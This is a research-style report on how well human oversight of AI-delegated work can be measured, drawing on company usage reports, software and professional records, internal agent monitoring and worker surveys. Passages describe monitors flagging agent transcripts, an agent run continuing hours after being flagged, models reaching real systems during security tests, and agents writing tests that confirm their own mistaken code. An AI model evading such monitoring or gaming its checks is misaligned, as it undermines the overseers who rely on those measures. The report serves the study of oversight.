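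This distinction is useful for measuring delegation, because explaining to a user how to assess a claim is different from assessing it for them. Tomlinson and colleagues also tested their classifications of work activities against the judgments of three people who had not seen the model's answers. But they measured success by users' thumbs-up ratings, which a user can give to a wrong answer they are happy with, and by a model's view of whether the chatbot had completed the task. They say they have no data on what happened after the conversations.

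OpenAI's latest release of this kind, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), sorts consumers' work-related use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), also from OpenAI, looks at people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. This is more relevant to oversight, because a shop manager who asks ChatGPT to draft a lease may lack the knowledge to notice a bad clause. But a record of the task doesn't show whether she then took the lease to a lawyer.

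Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides use into *automation* and *augmentation*. Readers can easily mistake these for unsupervised and supervised use. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business use through its API was automated, compared with about 50 per cent on its chat service. In November, augmentation made up 52 per cent of chat conversations, a figure that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* presented as evidence that most AI use involves "close human oversight".

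The categories "automation" and "augmentation" do not show whether users checked Claude's work. Automation covers tasks that the user hands over with little or no further input, but it includes asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which a user would probably do only after reading the draft. Augmentation includes conversations in which the user is learning something. If a tenant asked ten questions about eviction law and stopped paying rent because of the answers, the conversation would count as augmentation even if he had checked none of them.

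In the June edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) also rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the chat service and Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session produced one from a single request. This is good evidence that a product's design affects how much people delegate, but weaker evidence about who needs supervision, because tasks that leave a model little freedom can still be dangerous. Calculations and translations had some of the lowest autonomy scores, but an error in calculating a dose could kill someone.

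These reports do not show a reliable trend either. The February study rated autonomy from 1 to 10 and the June report from 1 to 5, using different definitions. The June report also replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, automation in Anthropic's API data fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026 because workflows were classified differently. Someone who saw only the percentages might think that businesses had started supervising Claude more closely.

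*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's main study of agents, measures how much work people delegate to them. It reports that weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. More than 10 per cent of users ran at least three Codex agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) puts that share at 25.6 per cent. Axios notes that a model estimated the task lengths, using a 0.1 per cent sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. The sample excluded company accounts.

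These records don't measure checking, but they suggest that the need for it is growing. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025. Lawyers can't read 13 times faster to keep up, although much of an agent's output consists of intermediate steps that nobody needs to read.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring the strain on oversight. By August, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The finding shows that reading everything had become impractical at one company, which makes AI agents and is an unusually early adopter. It doesn't prove that there was an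 oversight gap, because adequate oversight does not always require reading everything.

Shao and colleagues, the Stanford researchers who rated the stakes of Claude conversations, come closest to measuring oversight in chat. As Anthropic summarises their results, people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output rather than using it word for word. Both are signs of involvement, but someone can direct a piece of work and polish its wording without noticing that a figure is wrong. Anthropic also reports that over half of the conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Yet only 12 per cent of the conversations that Shao and colleagues could assess reached their top level of stakes. The same records can therefore make high-stakes use look common or fairly rare, depending on the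 threshold used.

### What companies choose to publish

A company that sells agents has an interest in showing that people use them widely and safely. The Codex study's six authors all list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of them are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors. Constantin (2026) objects in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure comes from OpenAI. That is no reason to think the figures are false, and growth in users is fairly easy to count. The greater problem is that the company chooses which questions to ask. Rapid growth makes good publicity, but a count of customers who approve medical or financial decisions without reading them could embarrass those customers and invite lawsuits. The absence of such a count from a company's reports is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare.

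AI companies sometimes publish unflattering findings about themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its classifier overstated human involvement and that its staff could not comfortably read all their agents' output. But it calls its headline figures "reassuring" because humans are usually in the loop, while its warning that Claude overstated their presence appears in the footnotes. It also advises governments against requiring approval of every action, a rule that would make its own products less convenient. The advice may well be right, but evidence that experienced users approve less and interrupt more does not show that they catch as many errors.

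Anthropic concedes that AI companies' analyses "often answer the lab's questions", and this year it let three outside groups investigate their own questions: the Stanford researchers, a laboratory at the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The agreements let Anthropic review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, confidential business information and accuracy. Anthropic also published the aggregate data, so other researchers can question the three groups' interpretations.

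Anthropic still had considerable control. It chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and had the final say over which results to share. It redacted or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups of conversations in each study. Those figures exclude one Oxford question, whose results it withheld entirely because the wording seemed to have misled the model. It says that where results revealed misuse, it withheld only descriptions of how users had evaded its safeguards. These losses were modest, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why.

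The choice of records is a more serious obstacle to detecting poorly supervised use. The pilot covered only consumer accounts, not Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the outside researchers could not have studied the insurer's system. Each study also drew a separate sample from a fixed period in April and May. Anthropic's privacy assessment relies partly on the samples being separate, and the company says it would have to revisit the assessment before supporting research that follows use over time.

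## Why is this harder to monitor outside software engineering?

Programmers kept detailed records of one another's work long before they used AI agents, because many people may edit the same program and one wrong line can break it for everyone. A firm that uses an agent for some of its programming can check those records to see what the agent changed, who approved the change and whether it worked. Hospitals, law firms and lenders also keep extensive records, but mostly for other purposes, such as finding out who opened a patient's file.

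### One code change, from agent to release

Suppose an insurer asks an agent to correct the part of its software that subtracts the excess, the first part of a claim, which the customer pays. In a well-run software team, the agent's edit leaves a record at five points:

1. A version-control system, usually Git, stores the edited lines, the time and the account that made the edit. It also keeps the previous version. Some tools add a label that names the agent as an author.
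2. Automated tests run on the edited program. One might enter a £500 claim with a £100 excess and reject the edit unless the result is £400.
3. A colleague reads the edit, asks for any changes and approves it under her own name.
4. A release log records when the new version went into use and which edits it contained.
5. If payments start to come out wrong, engineers trace the fault to the edit and restore the previous version. The insurer can later count how many of the agent's edits it had to reverse.

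The label is the least reliable of these records, because a programmer can copy code from a chatbot and submit it as her own. Chan and colleagues also expect people and AI systems to write parts of the same output. They suggest organisations may need new systems to track which parts are AI-generated, and cite a labelling standard from the makers of the coding tool Cursor.

Some teams skip steps, and a programmer who writes a script for her own use may have no tests or reviewer. Restoring the old version fixes only the program, so the insurer still has to find the customers it underpaid. Most of these records are private, but open-source projects publish their edits and often their reviewers' comments, which outside researchers can study. Medicine and law have no comparable public store of drafts and corrections.

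### A clinical note, a legal brief and a credit decision

In the case of the clinician whose software drafted a blood-thinner dose of 10 milligrams when the right dose was 5, the software company may hold the recording of the consultation and the draft, while the hospital holds the note she signed. Unless someone keeps the draft, there is no record of her correction, and the note looks the same as it would if the software had been right. If she had missed the error, no automated test would have rejected the note, though a pharmacist might have queried the dose. Otherwise, the patient might have started bleeding weeks later and gone to a different hospital, where the doctors would have had no reason to suspect the software.

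Records of a legal brief are spread across even more places. The court has the filed version and the name of the lawyer who signed it, and her firm may have earlier drafts. The AI company has the conversation in which she asked for the brief, and a legal database may have a record of the cases she opened. A computer can quickly check whether a cited case exists, but a lawyer usually has to read the case to decide whether it supports the argument. The result of the lawsuit is a poor guide to the brief's quality, because a client can lose despite a good brief, and many cases settle without a ruling.

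The credit decision is the best recorded of the three. A lender normally stores the application, the score and the decision, though the scoring model may belong to another company. It also learns which of its loans go bad. If it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, it knows that 5 per cent of its approvals failed, but not how many of the 300 people it refused would have repaid. If an AI system wrongly refuses applicants, those errors therefore never appear in the lender's results. US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons, or that they can ask for them, but the reasons don't show whether a loan officer looked at the file.

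| | Code change | Clinical note | Legal brief | Credit decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | Kept, but not always labelled | Often missing from the patient's record | Spread over the law firm and the AI company | Private to the lender or its supplier |
| Quick test | Automated tests | None for most facts | Only for whether cited cases exist | None for a single decision |
| Named approver | Reviewer | Clinician who signs | Lawyer who signs | Missing if the decision is automatic |
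| Outcome | Often visible within days | Spread over clinics, pharmacies and hospitals | Unclear, and private if the case settles | Missing for refused applicants |
| Reversal | Restore the old version | Correct the note, but not a dose already taken | Correct the filing, if there is time | Reconsider, if the applicant complains |

### Why the records are missing

Several obstacles cause these gaps, and removing one may leave the others in place. Some make it hard to tell how much work people delegate to AI. Outside software engineering, people often draft, check and approve work in separate places, so there is no shared record of it. For example, a senior lawyer may correct a brief on paper. A hospital may buy its note-taking, scan-reading and billing software from three companies, each with its own log format. Anyone who wanted to know how much of a patient's care involved AI would have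 to combine all three logs.

Personal accounts and privately run models hide delegation from different people. If a lawyer uses a chatbot on her own phone, the AI company has a record but her firm does not. If a bank runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the bank can log everything, but the model's developer sees nothing, so no provider study would include that use. A ban on personal accounts might help the law firm, but it would not make the bank's work more visible to outsiders.

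Other obstacles make it hard to tell how good the checking was. The insurer's test depends on having one correct answer, £400, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a brief omits something important. Chan and colleagues write that, within AI research, defects in code are relatively easy to define, while people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper. They add that defects in a paper may emerge long after publication.

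Checking can also require as much expertise as doing the work. A computer can rerun the test on the excess with almost no human effort, but a second opinion on a scan takes another radiologist's time. Getting one for every scan might use up most of the time that AI had saved the hospital. Some outcomes also arrive only years later, or never, and better logs cannot supply them.

Confidentiality makes all of this harder for outsiders to study. Patients and clients have good reasons to want it, and a hospital can still check its own work or publish totals. The lack of a quick test and the delay in outcomes are probably the hardest obstacles to remove, because they arise from the work itself. Firms could change most of the others by choosing different software, contracts or rules.

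Software has milder forms of these problems too. A security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and tests catch only the kinds of mistakes someone thought to test for.

### Good logs and hurried reviewers

Complete records do not guarantee careful review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. Some restricted an agent before it started, for example by listing things it must never delete. Many agreed on a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces. The developers rarely watched the agent work, and they talked most about reviewing the result.

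They did so with very different degrees of care. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly how the code worked. Others took shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues group into four kinds:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- accepting the code because it passed the tests
- skimming the output or the agent's summary for anything odd
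- trusting the agent on subjects the developer did not know well

Version control could record the same approval in all of these cases. One participant had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A company could have a complete record of that feature, with a named reviewer who had read all of it, and still have had no one competent to judge it.

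A passing test can mislead in a similar way. Several participants said that relying on tests makes sense only if the tests are good, and agents sometimes write the tests too. If an agent works from the mistaken assumption that the insurer charges the excess twice, it may write code that pays £300 and a test that expects £300.

Agents can also wear down a careful reviewer. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts of the code, so the developer felt they had to review everything again. Because developers hadn't written the code themselves, even small changes could be hard to make. One participant spent a long time working out how to change a font size.

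The researchers initially disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or simply a way of coping. They came to regard them as imperfect but necessary. Some shortcuts are surely reasonable, and several developers gave agents more freedom on prototypes, where a mistake matters less. The study cannot show how many errors got through, because it relied on developers' own accounts of their work. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest may be why they rarely watched the agents. Agents now do much longer jobs, so habits may have changed.

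### AI companies as the best-recorded case

An AI company usually cannot see what a customer's staff do with a model's answer. When its own employees use its agents, it may be able to follow the work from the request to the finished product, because it can combine records of the AI use with records of the resulting work. It can also search old records when it learns of a new problem. After finding that its models had reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what its models did. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

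An earlier, narrower search had missed some transcripts. One of the four incidents Anthropic eventually found dated from January, months before anyone noticed it. The claims office could do the same kind of review only if someone had kept both the AI system's recommendations and the files they were based on.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for AI companies. Several concern oversight, including four that other employers could adapt.

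In a survey, staff could describe AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and what oversight anyone exercised, but their answers wouldn't reveal whether the decisions were good.

Software could also measure how staff divide their time, including how long they spend reviewing AI output. These measurements would quickly reveal the problem in the claims office, where the employee spends four seconds per file, or less than 27 minutes a day on 400 claims. Time is an imperfect measure of attention, though, because a reviewer can leave a file open while making coffee or do much of her thinking away from the screen. Employees may also object to software that monitors their screens.

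A company could instead check a random sample of finished work for defects, a method Chan and colleagues call an *oversight effectiveness retrospective*. For each item, it would record what kind of human review took place, whether AI helped with it, how serious any defects were and when someone found them. It would then compare defect rates at different levels of review. This comes closest to measuring the share of delegated work with adequate oversight, which is q in the formula for U.

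Comparing defect rates across levels of review can mislead, because companies tend to review their riskiest work most closely. If careful reviewers found 50 defects in 1,000 difficult edits and hurried reviewers found 20 in 1,000 easy ones, careful review would appear to go with worse work. Counting only the defects that reach customers would help, but difficult edits might still produce more of them. A fairer test would randomly assign similar edits to different levels of review. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may define review differently, from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

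The fourth measure is a list of what AI systems may do and which actions need human approval. Companies must make these decisions anyway, so the list is fairly easy to compile. But it records only the rules, and the claims office's entry would probably read "employee approves all payments".

Chan and colleagues consider the survey, the time records and the permission list the most feasible places to start, and expect the study of defects to take the most effort. That is unfortunate, because the other three can all show good results while reviewers miss serious mistakes. The measures are more informative together. If AI's role in important decisions and the defect rate in its work both rose, a company would have good reason to investigate.

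### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic has published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of its research AI performs, how well people can oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) combine these figures with Anthropic's August risk report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and want governments to require more disclosure.

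AI monitors at Anthropic reportedly flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful. Automated filtering and summarising then reduce these to about 50, which people read. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it says the monitors flag one or two in every thousand. That implies a total of roughly 50 million to 100 million a week, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million.

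Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March report that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions went to a person for review. This does not show that OpenAI is more careful than Anthropic, because OpenAI's figure covers coding sessions while Anthropic's covers its most-used internal platform, and the companies may divide an agent's work into transcripts differently.

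The underlying numbers come from the companies, but Pistillo and colleagues calculated the shares. The Anthropic figure takes the flags from one document and the human reviews from another, so it would be wrong if the two described different monitoring systems. It also counts only dedicated safety review. An engineer who reads an agent's code before approving it is also supervising the agent, but she isn't counted in the 50. So when Pistillo and colleagues write that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity, they leave out this kind of supervision.

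Even if every number is correct, a tiny share of transcripts read by people would not prove that oversight was poor. Suppose Anthropic's agents produce 75 million transcripts a week and 100 of them contain serious misconduct. If people read 50,000 random transcripts a week, they would find a bad one about every 15 weeks. If monitors and filters worked well and chose 50 transcripts for people to read instead, 40 of those might be bad. Reviewers would catch far more while reading a thousandth as much. But people would also read 50 if the filters had found only two of the 100, so the share they read does not show how well the oversight works.

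No company has published how many serious problems get past every stage, which is the number that matters. According to Pistillo and colleagues, outside testers have planted problems to see whether some of the automated monitors catch them, but no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review steps. The gap Apollo describes is real, although Apollo ran the tests of the monitors and so has some interest in recommending more tests.

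The share also doesn't measure how quickly people act. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week, which may be soon enough to learn from a mistake but too late to stop an agent. A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm Anthropic's reviewers. At 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to read 5,000, though Anthropic could presumably assign more people in an emergency.

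Monitoring can also miss activity entirely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, which implies that some had lacked it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped contractor platforms from blocking dangerous requests and logging flagged ones, and that went uncorrected for almost a year.

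Outsiders see even less. METR's evaluators had access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on summaries, even where the records are unusually detailed.

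### What hospitals, lenders and traders already record

Some regulated fields keep better records than many software teams do, so the contrast with software is easy to overstate. US rules require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. A typical audit trail shows who opened which part of a patient's file, when, and what they changed. Hospitals use it mainly to investigate privacy breaches, but it can also provide evidence of checking. For example, it could show that a clinician opened the patient's medication list before signing a note. That is more informative than the approval of a code change, which may not show whether the reviewer consulted anything.

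The audit trail might not show that AI had written the draft, or that the draft contained the wrong dose. A hospital could fill that gap by storing each draft with the software's version number and comparing it with the signed note. The number of corrections would be hard to interpret alone, because a clinician may change little either when the draft is good or when she has not read it. To tell these cases apart, the hospital would also need to keep the recordings, with patients' consent, long enough to check a random sample of signed notes against them.

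Unlike most clinical notes, the trade reports that EU investment firms send to their regulators must identify the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade. If the firm made the investment decision itself, the report must also identify the person or algorithm responsible for that decision. A regulator can therefore count trades attributed to algorithms. But if a trader asks a chatbot which bond to buy and enters the order herself, the firm will name her in the report. The report also doesn't show whether anyone was supervising the algorithm. Regulators would need a field for AI advice and a record of who could stop the system and when they did.

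Lawyers who charge by the hour record the time they spend on each task, often in units of six minutes. In principle, a firm could use these entries to see whether review time fell after it started using AI. But the entries are confidential, and they record billable time, which may differ from the time a lawyer spent reading.

US mortgage lenders come closest to recording both the machine's advice and the final decision. Since 2018, reporting rules have required them to report the outcome of each application, along with the name and result of certain automated underwriting systems, which assess whether a loan qualifies. Regulators can therefore calculate how often a lender departs from a system's recommendation, though the public data omits the system's result. The requirement applies to systems from bodies that buy, insure or guarantee mortgages, such as Fannie Mae, and would not cover an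 AI system that a lender had built for itself.

Extending the rule to those systems would show how much lenders delegate. A lender that never disagreed with its system would deserve a closer look, because it might have either an excellent system or inattentive staff. To find out which, someone would have to independently re-examine a sample of applications, including some the lender had refused.

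## What do surveys of workers and firms reveal?

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about AI use that isn't logged. Surveys also reach people who don't use AI, who are missing from providers' records, so they can estimate what share of workers or firms use it. But statistical agencies and economists designed the large national surveys to track the spread of a technology, so most of the questions are about whether people use AI, and hardly any are about what they do with the output.

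### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) covers 1.2 million businesses, which take turns to answer, and produces results every two weeks. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's review for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts the response rate at about 10 to 15 per cent. The survey's questionnaire (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025) asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover use in any business function. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported the latest reading, 25.0 per cent, on 4 December.

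A firm can answer yes, no or "do not know". The claims office would answer yes whether or not its employee read every file.

The Census Bureau sometimes adds a longer set of AI questions to its survey, most recently from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). In this supplement, firms report which of 15 business functions, including finance and legal compliance, use AI. The supplement has no questions about the stakes of the work or the review of AI output. The question closest to delegation is whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, supplemented an employee's task or introduced a new one. Firms that choose the first answer then report whether AI took over a small, moderate or large number of tasks.

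*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that 66 per cent of firms using AI rely on it solely to augment tasks, but this is weak evidence that people remain in charge of the results. The claims office could reasonably say that AI supplements its employee's work, since he still presses the button. If it said instead that AI had taken over tasks, the number it reported would be small, because assessing claims is one task however many thousand times a year the system does it. The 66 per cent figure also depends on which firms count as users. Goldschlag cites the same research as showing that 44 per cent of AI-using firms use it to augment workers at all. The two figures cannot both be true of the same group of firms, so they presumably have different denominators.

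Eurostat's yearly survey asks European enterprises with at least ten employees which AI technologies they use and for what purposes. In 2025, 20 per cent used at least one, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. In a fortnightly business survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 23 per cent of firms reported using AI in September 2025. Comparing these figures with the American ones is risky, partly because Eurostat excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, and about 57 per cent of firms in the United States have fewer than five.

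### Surveys of workers

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) covers roughly 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter. Respondents belong to a commercial online panel and receive a small payment, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Because the panel is not a random sample, the researchers choose and weight respondents to match official statistics. The results then agree closely with government surveys on matters such as earnings and hours worked. The main AI question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share of workers answering yes rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 45 per cent in May 2026, according to a St. Louis Fed summary with the same title, published in September 2026.

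Since August 2025 the survey has also shown each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation in O\*NET. Workers tick the tasks they do, and AI users then tick the ones that generative AI regularly helps with. Nearly 14,000 workers have answered.

Some results are mildly reassuring. Only 16.8 per cent of medical secretaries use AI at work, although a common measure of what AI could do for them predicts 61 per cent. Workers also use it less than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents are accurate and comply with rules. The St. Louis Fed column links this to privacy rules and how serious errors can be. But people use AI more than predicted for researching laws and precedents, where errors can also be serious, and almost 80 per cent of personal financial advisers use it for some part of their work.

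These percentages are shares of people, but they are easy to mistake for *a*, the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Suppose 40 of 100 lawyers say that AI regularly helps with their legal research, and each of the 40 uses it for one search in ten. If all the lawyers do the same number of searches, AI is used in 4 per cent of searches, but the survey would report 40 per cent. The word "help" is also vague, since it covers anything from suggesting a few search terms to writing the whole memo.

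The task data show a weakness in the AI companies' records. Bick and colleagues compared their results with task shares that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had derived from conversations, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. One likely reason is that the software that classifies conversations usually has no information about the user's job. It labels more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, yet only 2.4 per cent of workers have an occupation for which O\*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of another task, such as drafting a contract. A provider's statistics might therefore put a lawyer changing a settlement agreement in the same category as a student polishing an invitation, while a survey that starts from the occupation can separate them.

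Gallup surveys a randomly recruited panel every quarter, and a February round included 23,717 employees (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026). By August, 16 per cent of employees were using AI daily, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 53 per cent at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup also tracks whether managers support AI use and whether employers have explained their plans for it, but its regular indicators don't cover checking of AI output. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. They may be putting the saved effort into reviewing what AI wrote or into other tasks.

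| Survey | Who answers | Latest share using AI | Nearest question to supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | US firms, every two weeks | 25% (December 2026) | Whether AI took over employees' tasks (supplement only) |
| RPS | US adults, quarterly | 45% of workers (May 2026) | Which tasks AI regularly helps with |
| Gallup | US employees, quarterly | 53% of employees, at least a few times a year (August 2026) | Whether managers support AI use |
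| Eurostat | EU firms with ten or more employees, yearly | 20% (2025) | What firms use AI for |
| Office for National Statistics | UK firms, fortnightly | 23% (September 2025) | Which AI technologies firms use |

### Finance, hospitals and the professions

Regulators and professional bodies sometimes ask better questions, because they know what can go wrong in their field. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, ask firms how autonomously each AI system makes decisions and how much it matters to the business. In their 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, firms said that 55 per cent of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2 per cent were fully autonomous. They rated 16 per cent of uses as highly important.

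This survey comes much closer to what we would need to count poorly supervised uses, since it covers both autonomy and a version of stakes, namely how important each use is to the firm. However, importance to a bank is different from the harm a mistake could do to a customer. The headline figures also don't show how many of the highly important uses were autonomous. A model that scores every loan application counts as one use, as does a tool that summarises meetings. The claims office could truthfully put its system in a category with human involvement.

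In the same survey, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. This result may be more revealing because it bears on firms' ability to oversee AI, and they had little reason to exaggerate the gaps in their understanding.

The most useful question to ask hospitals is whether they test a system on their own patients, because a model that works well elsewhere can fail locally, as the sepsis-prediction model did. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65 per cent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had tested a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had tested for bias. The survey doesn't show how good the tests were, or whether doctors then checked the weaker models'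 output more closely.

Surveys of individual professionals have mostly tracked whether they use AI rather than whether they check its output. The American Medical Association found that 66 per cent of physicians used AI in 2024, up from 38 per cent in 2023, and the American Bar Association reported a rise from 11 to 30 per cent among lawyers over the same period.

### How one year produced both 9 and 78 per cent

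Goldschlag shows that estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 per cent. The lowest comes from BTOS under its old wording. The highest comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put AI questions to 1,032 executives in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) combines such answers with those of executives in Britain, Germany and Australia, and finds that 69 per cent of firms use AI.

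In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board, Allen (2026) tries to explain why BTOS put AI adoption at 18 per cent at the end of 2025 when the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives put it at 78 per cent. He thinks the main reason is probably that the surveys sample different firms and weight them differently. BTOS counts every firm once, and most firms are tiny. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by number of employees, so a bank with 10,000 staff counts a thousand times as much as a shop with ten.

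A later result suggests that this explains only a modest part of the gap. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the BTOS answers by employment, the share rose from 18 to 32 per cent, closing 14 points of a 60-point gap. Much of the rest may come from differences in the questions. The Atlanta Fed's list of AI technologies includes robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a warehouse with a robot might count as an AI user even if nobody there used a chatbot. But 54 per cent of the workforce was at firms that used large language models, so robots can't account for the whole difference. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, though Goldschlag cites an analysis of BTOS respondents that suggests this effect is small. The firms that agree to answer each survey may also differ.

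The change to BTOS in November 2025 is a cleaner example, because only the question's wording changed. Reported use jumped from 10 to 17 per cent, almost as large a rise as the survey has recorded in the year since. It rose by 159 per cent in manufacturing, compared with 47 per cent in professional services, probably because a factory may use AI in its office without using it to make anything. Someone unaware of the new wording might have concluded that manufacturers had rapidly adopted AI that autumn.

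Smaller changes to a survey can also make its results hard to compare over time. In 2025 Gallup added a "don't know" option to its question about whether employers had adopted AI, and it warns against comparing the answers with earlier ones. Questions about individual use also vary. The Pew Research Center asked workers how much of their work "is done with AI", and reported that 21 per cent used it in 2025. Workers in the RPS are asked simply whether they use generative AI for their job, and 41 per cent said they did in November 2025.

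A survey about supervision would probably be even more sensitive to wording than one about AI use, because "review" is more ambiguous than "use". Reviewing a document might mean glancing at it for typing errors to one person and checking every figure against its source to another.

### What happens when a survey does ask about review

Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed Americans in December 2025. The headline finding of its *AI Oversight Gap Report* is that 35 per cent of workers "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output before using it. In August 2026 the company reported that 97 per cent of workers put human judgment first. Someone who saw only one of these numbers might think supervision was collapsing or almost universal, depending on which one they saw.

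The 35 per cent seems to be the sum of two answers. Eighteen per cent of respondents said they usually trust AI output as it is, and 17 per cent said they review it only when something seems off. People in the second group may be skimming everything, because they would have to look at the output to notice anything off. Whether skimming is enough depends on what they are working on, which the survey didn't cover.

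It is also unclear which respondents the 35 per cent describes. Only 40 per cent said they had ever used AI tools for work, yet the answers about reviewing add up to 100 per cent. If only the users answered that question, the 35 per cent amounts to 14 per cent of workers. If everyone answered, more than half of the replies came from people describing how they would behave with a tool they had never used at work. Oddly, 52 per cent also said AI plays some role in their working week, 12 points more than the share who said they had used it for work.

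The August and December figures can both be accurate. Most people would agree that human judgment should come first, and someone can sincerely believe this and still approve a file in four seconds. Companies like Resume Now often run surveys to attract press coverage, and striking numbers get more of it. The answers may still be true, but neither survey provides a usable estimate of how much work is poorly supervised, and comparing the two doesn't show a trend.

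### Why honest and dishonest answers can both be wrong

Even a better-designed survey would depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. In the Resume Now survey, 15 per cent of respondents said they had used AI at work without telling their manager. That is more than a third of those who used AI, although the sample is too doubtful for the exact share to mean much. Surveys of firms miss such use unless the manager has guessed. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between adoption surveys, since so many executives now report using AI. But hidden use still matters for supervision, because a manager can't have work checked if she doesn't know that AI did it.

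In the last BTOS rounds of 2025, 10 to 11 per cent of respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. If all of their firms did, the true share of firms using AI would have been about 28 per cent instead of 18. Far more respondents might be unsure how carefully their staff check AI output, since few firms measure it.

Surveys can also miss AI that is built into other software. The RPS mentions ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI that comes as part of another program. A claims handler who doesn't know that a language model fills in the "suggested decision" box on her screen will honestly say that she doesn't use AI. Her use of it might be among the worst supervised, because she has no reason to watch for the mistakes that language models make.

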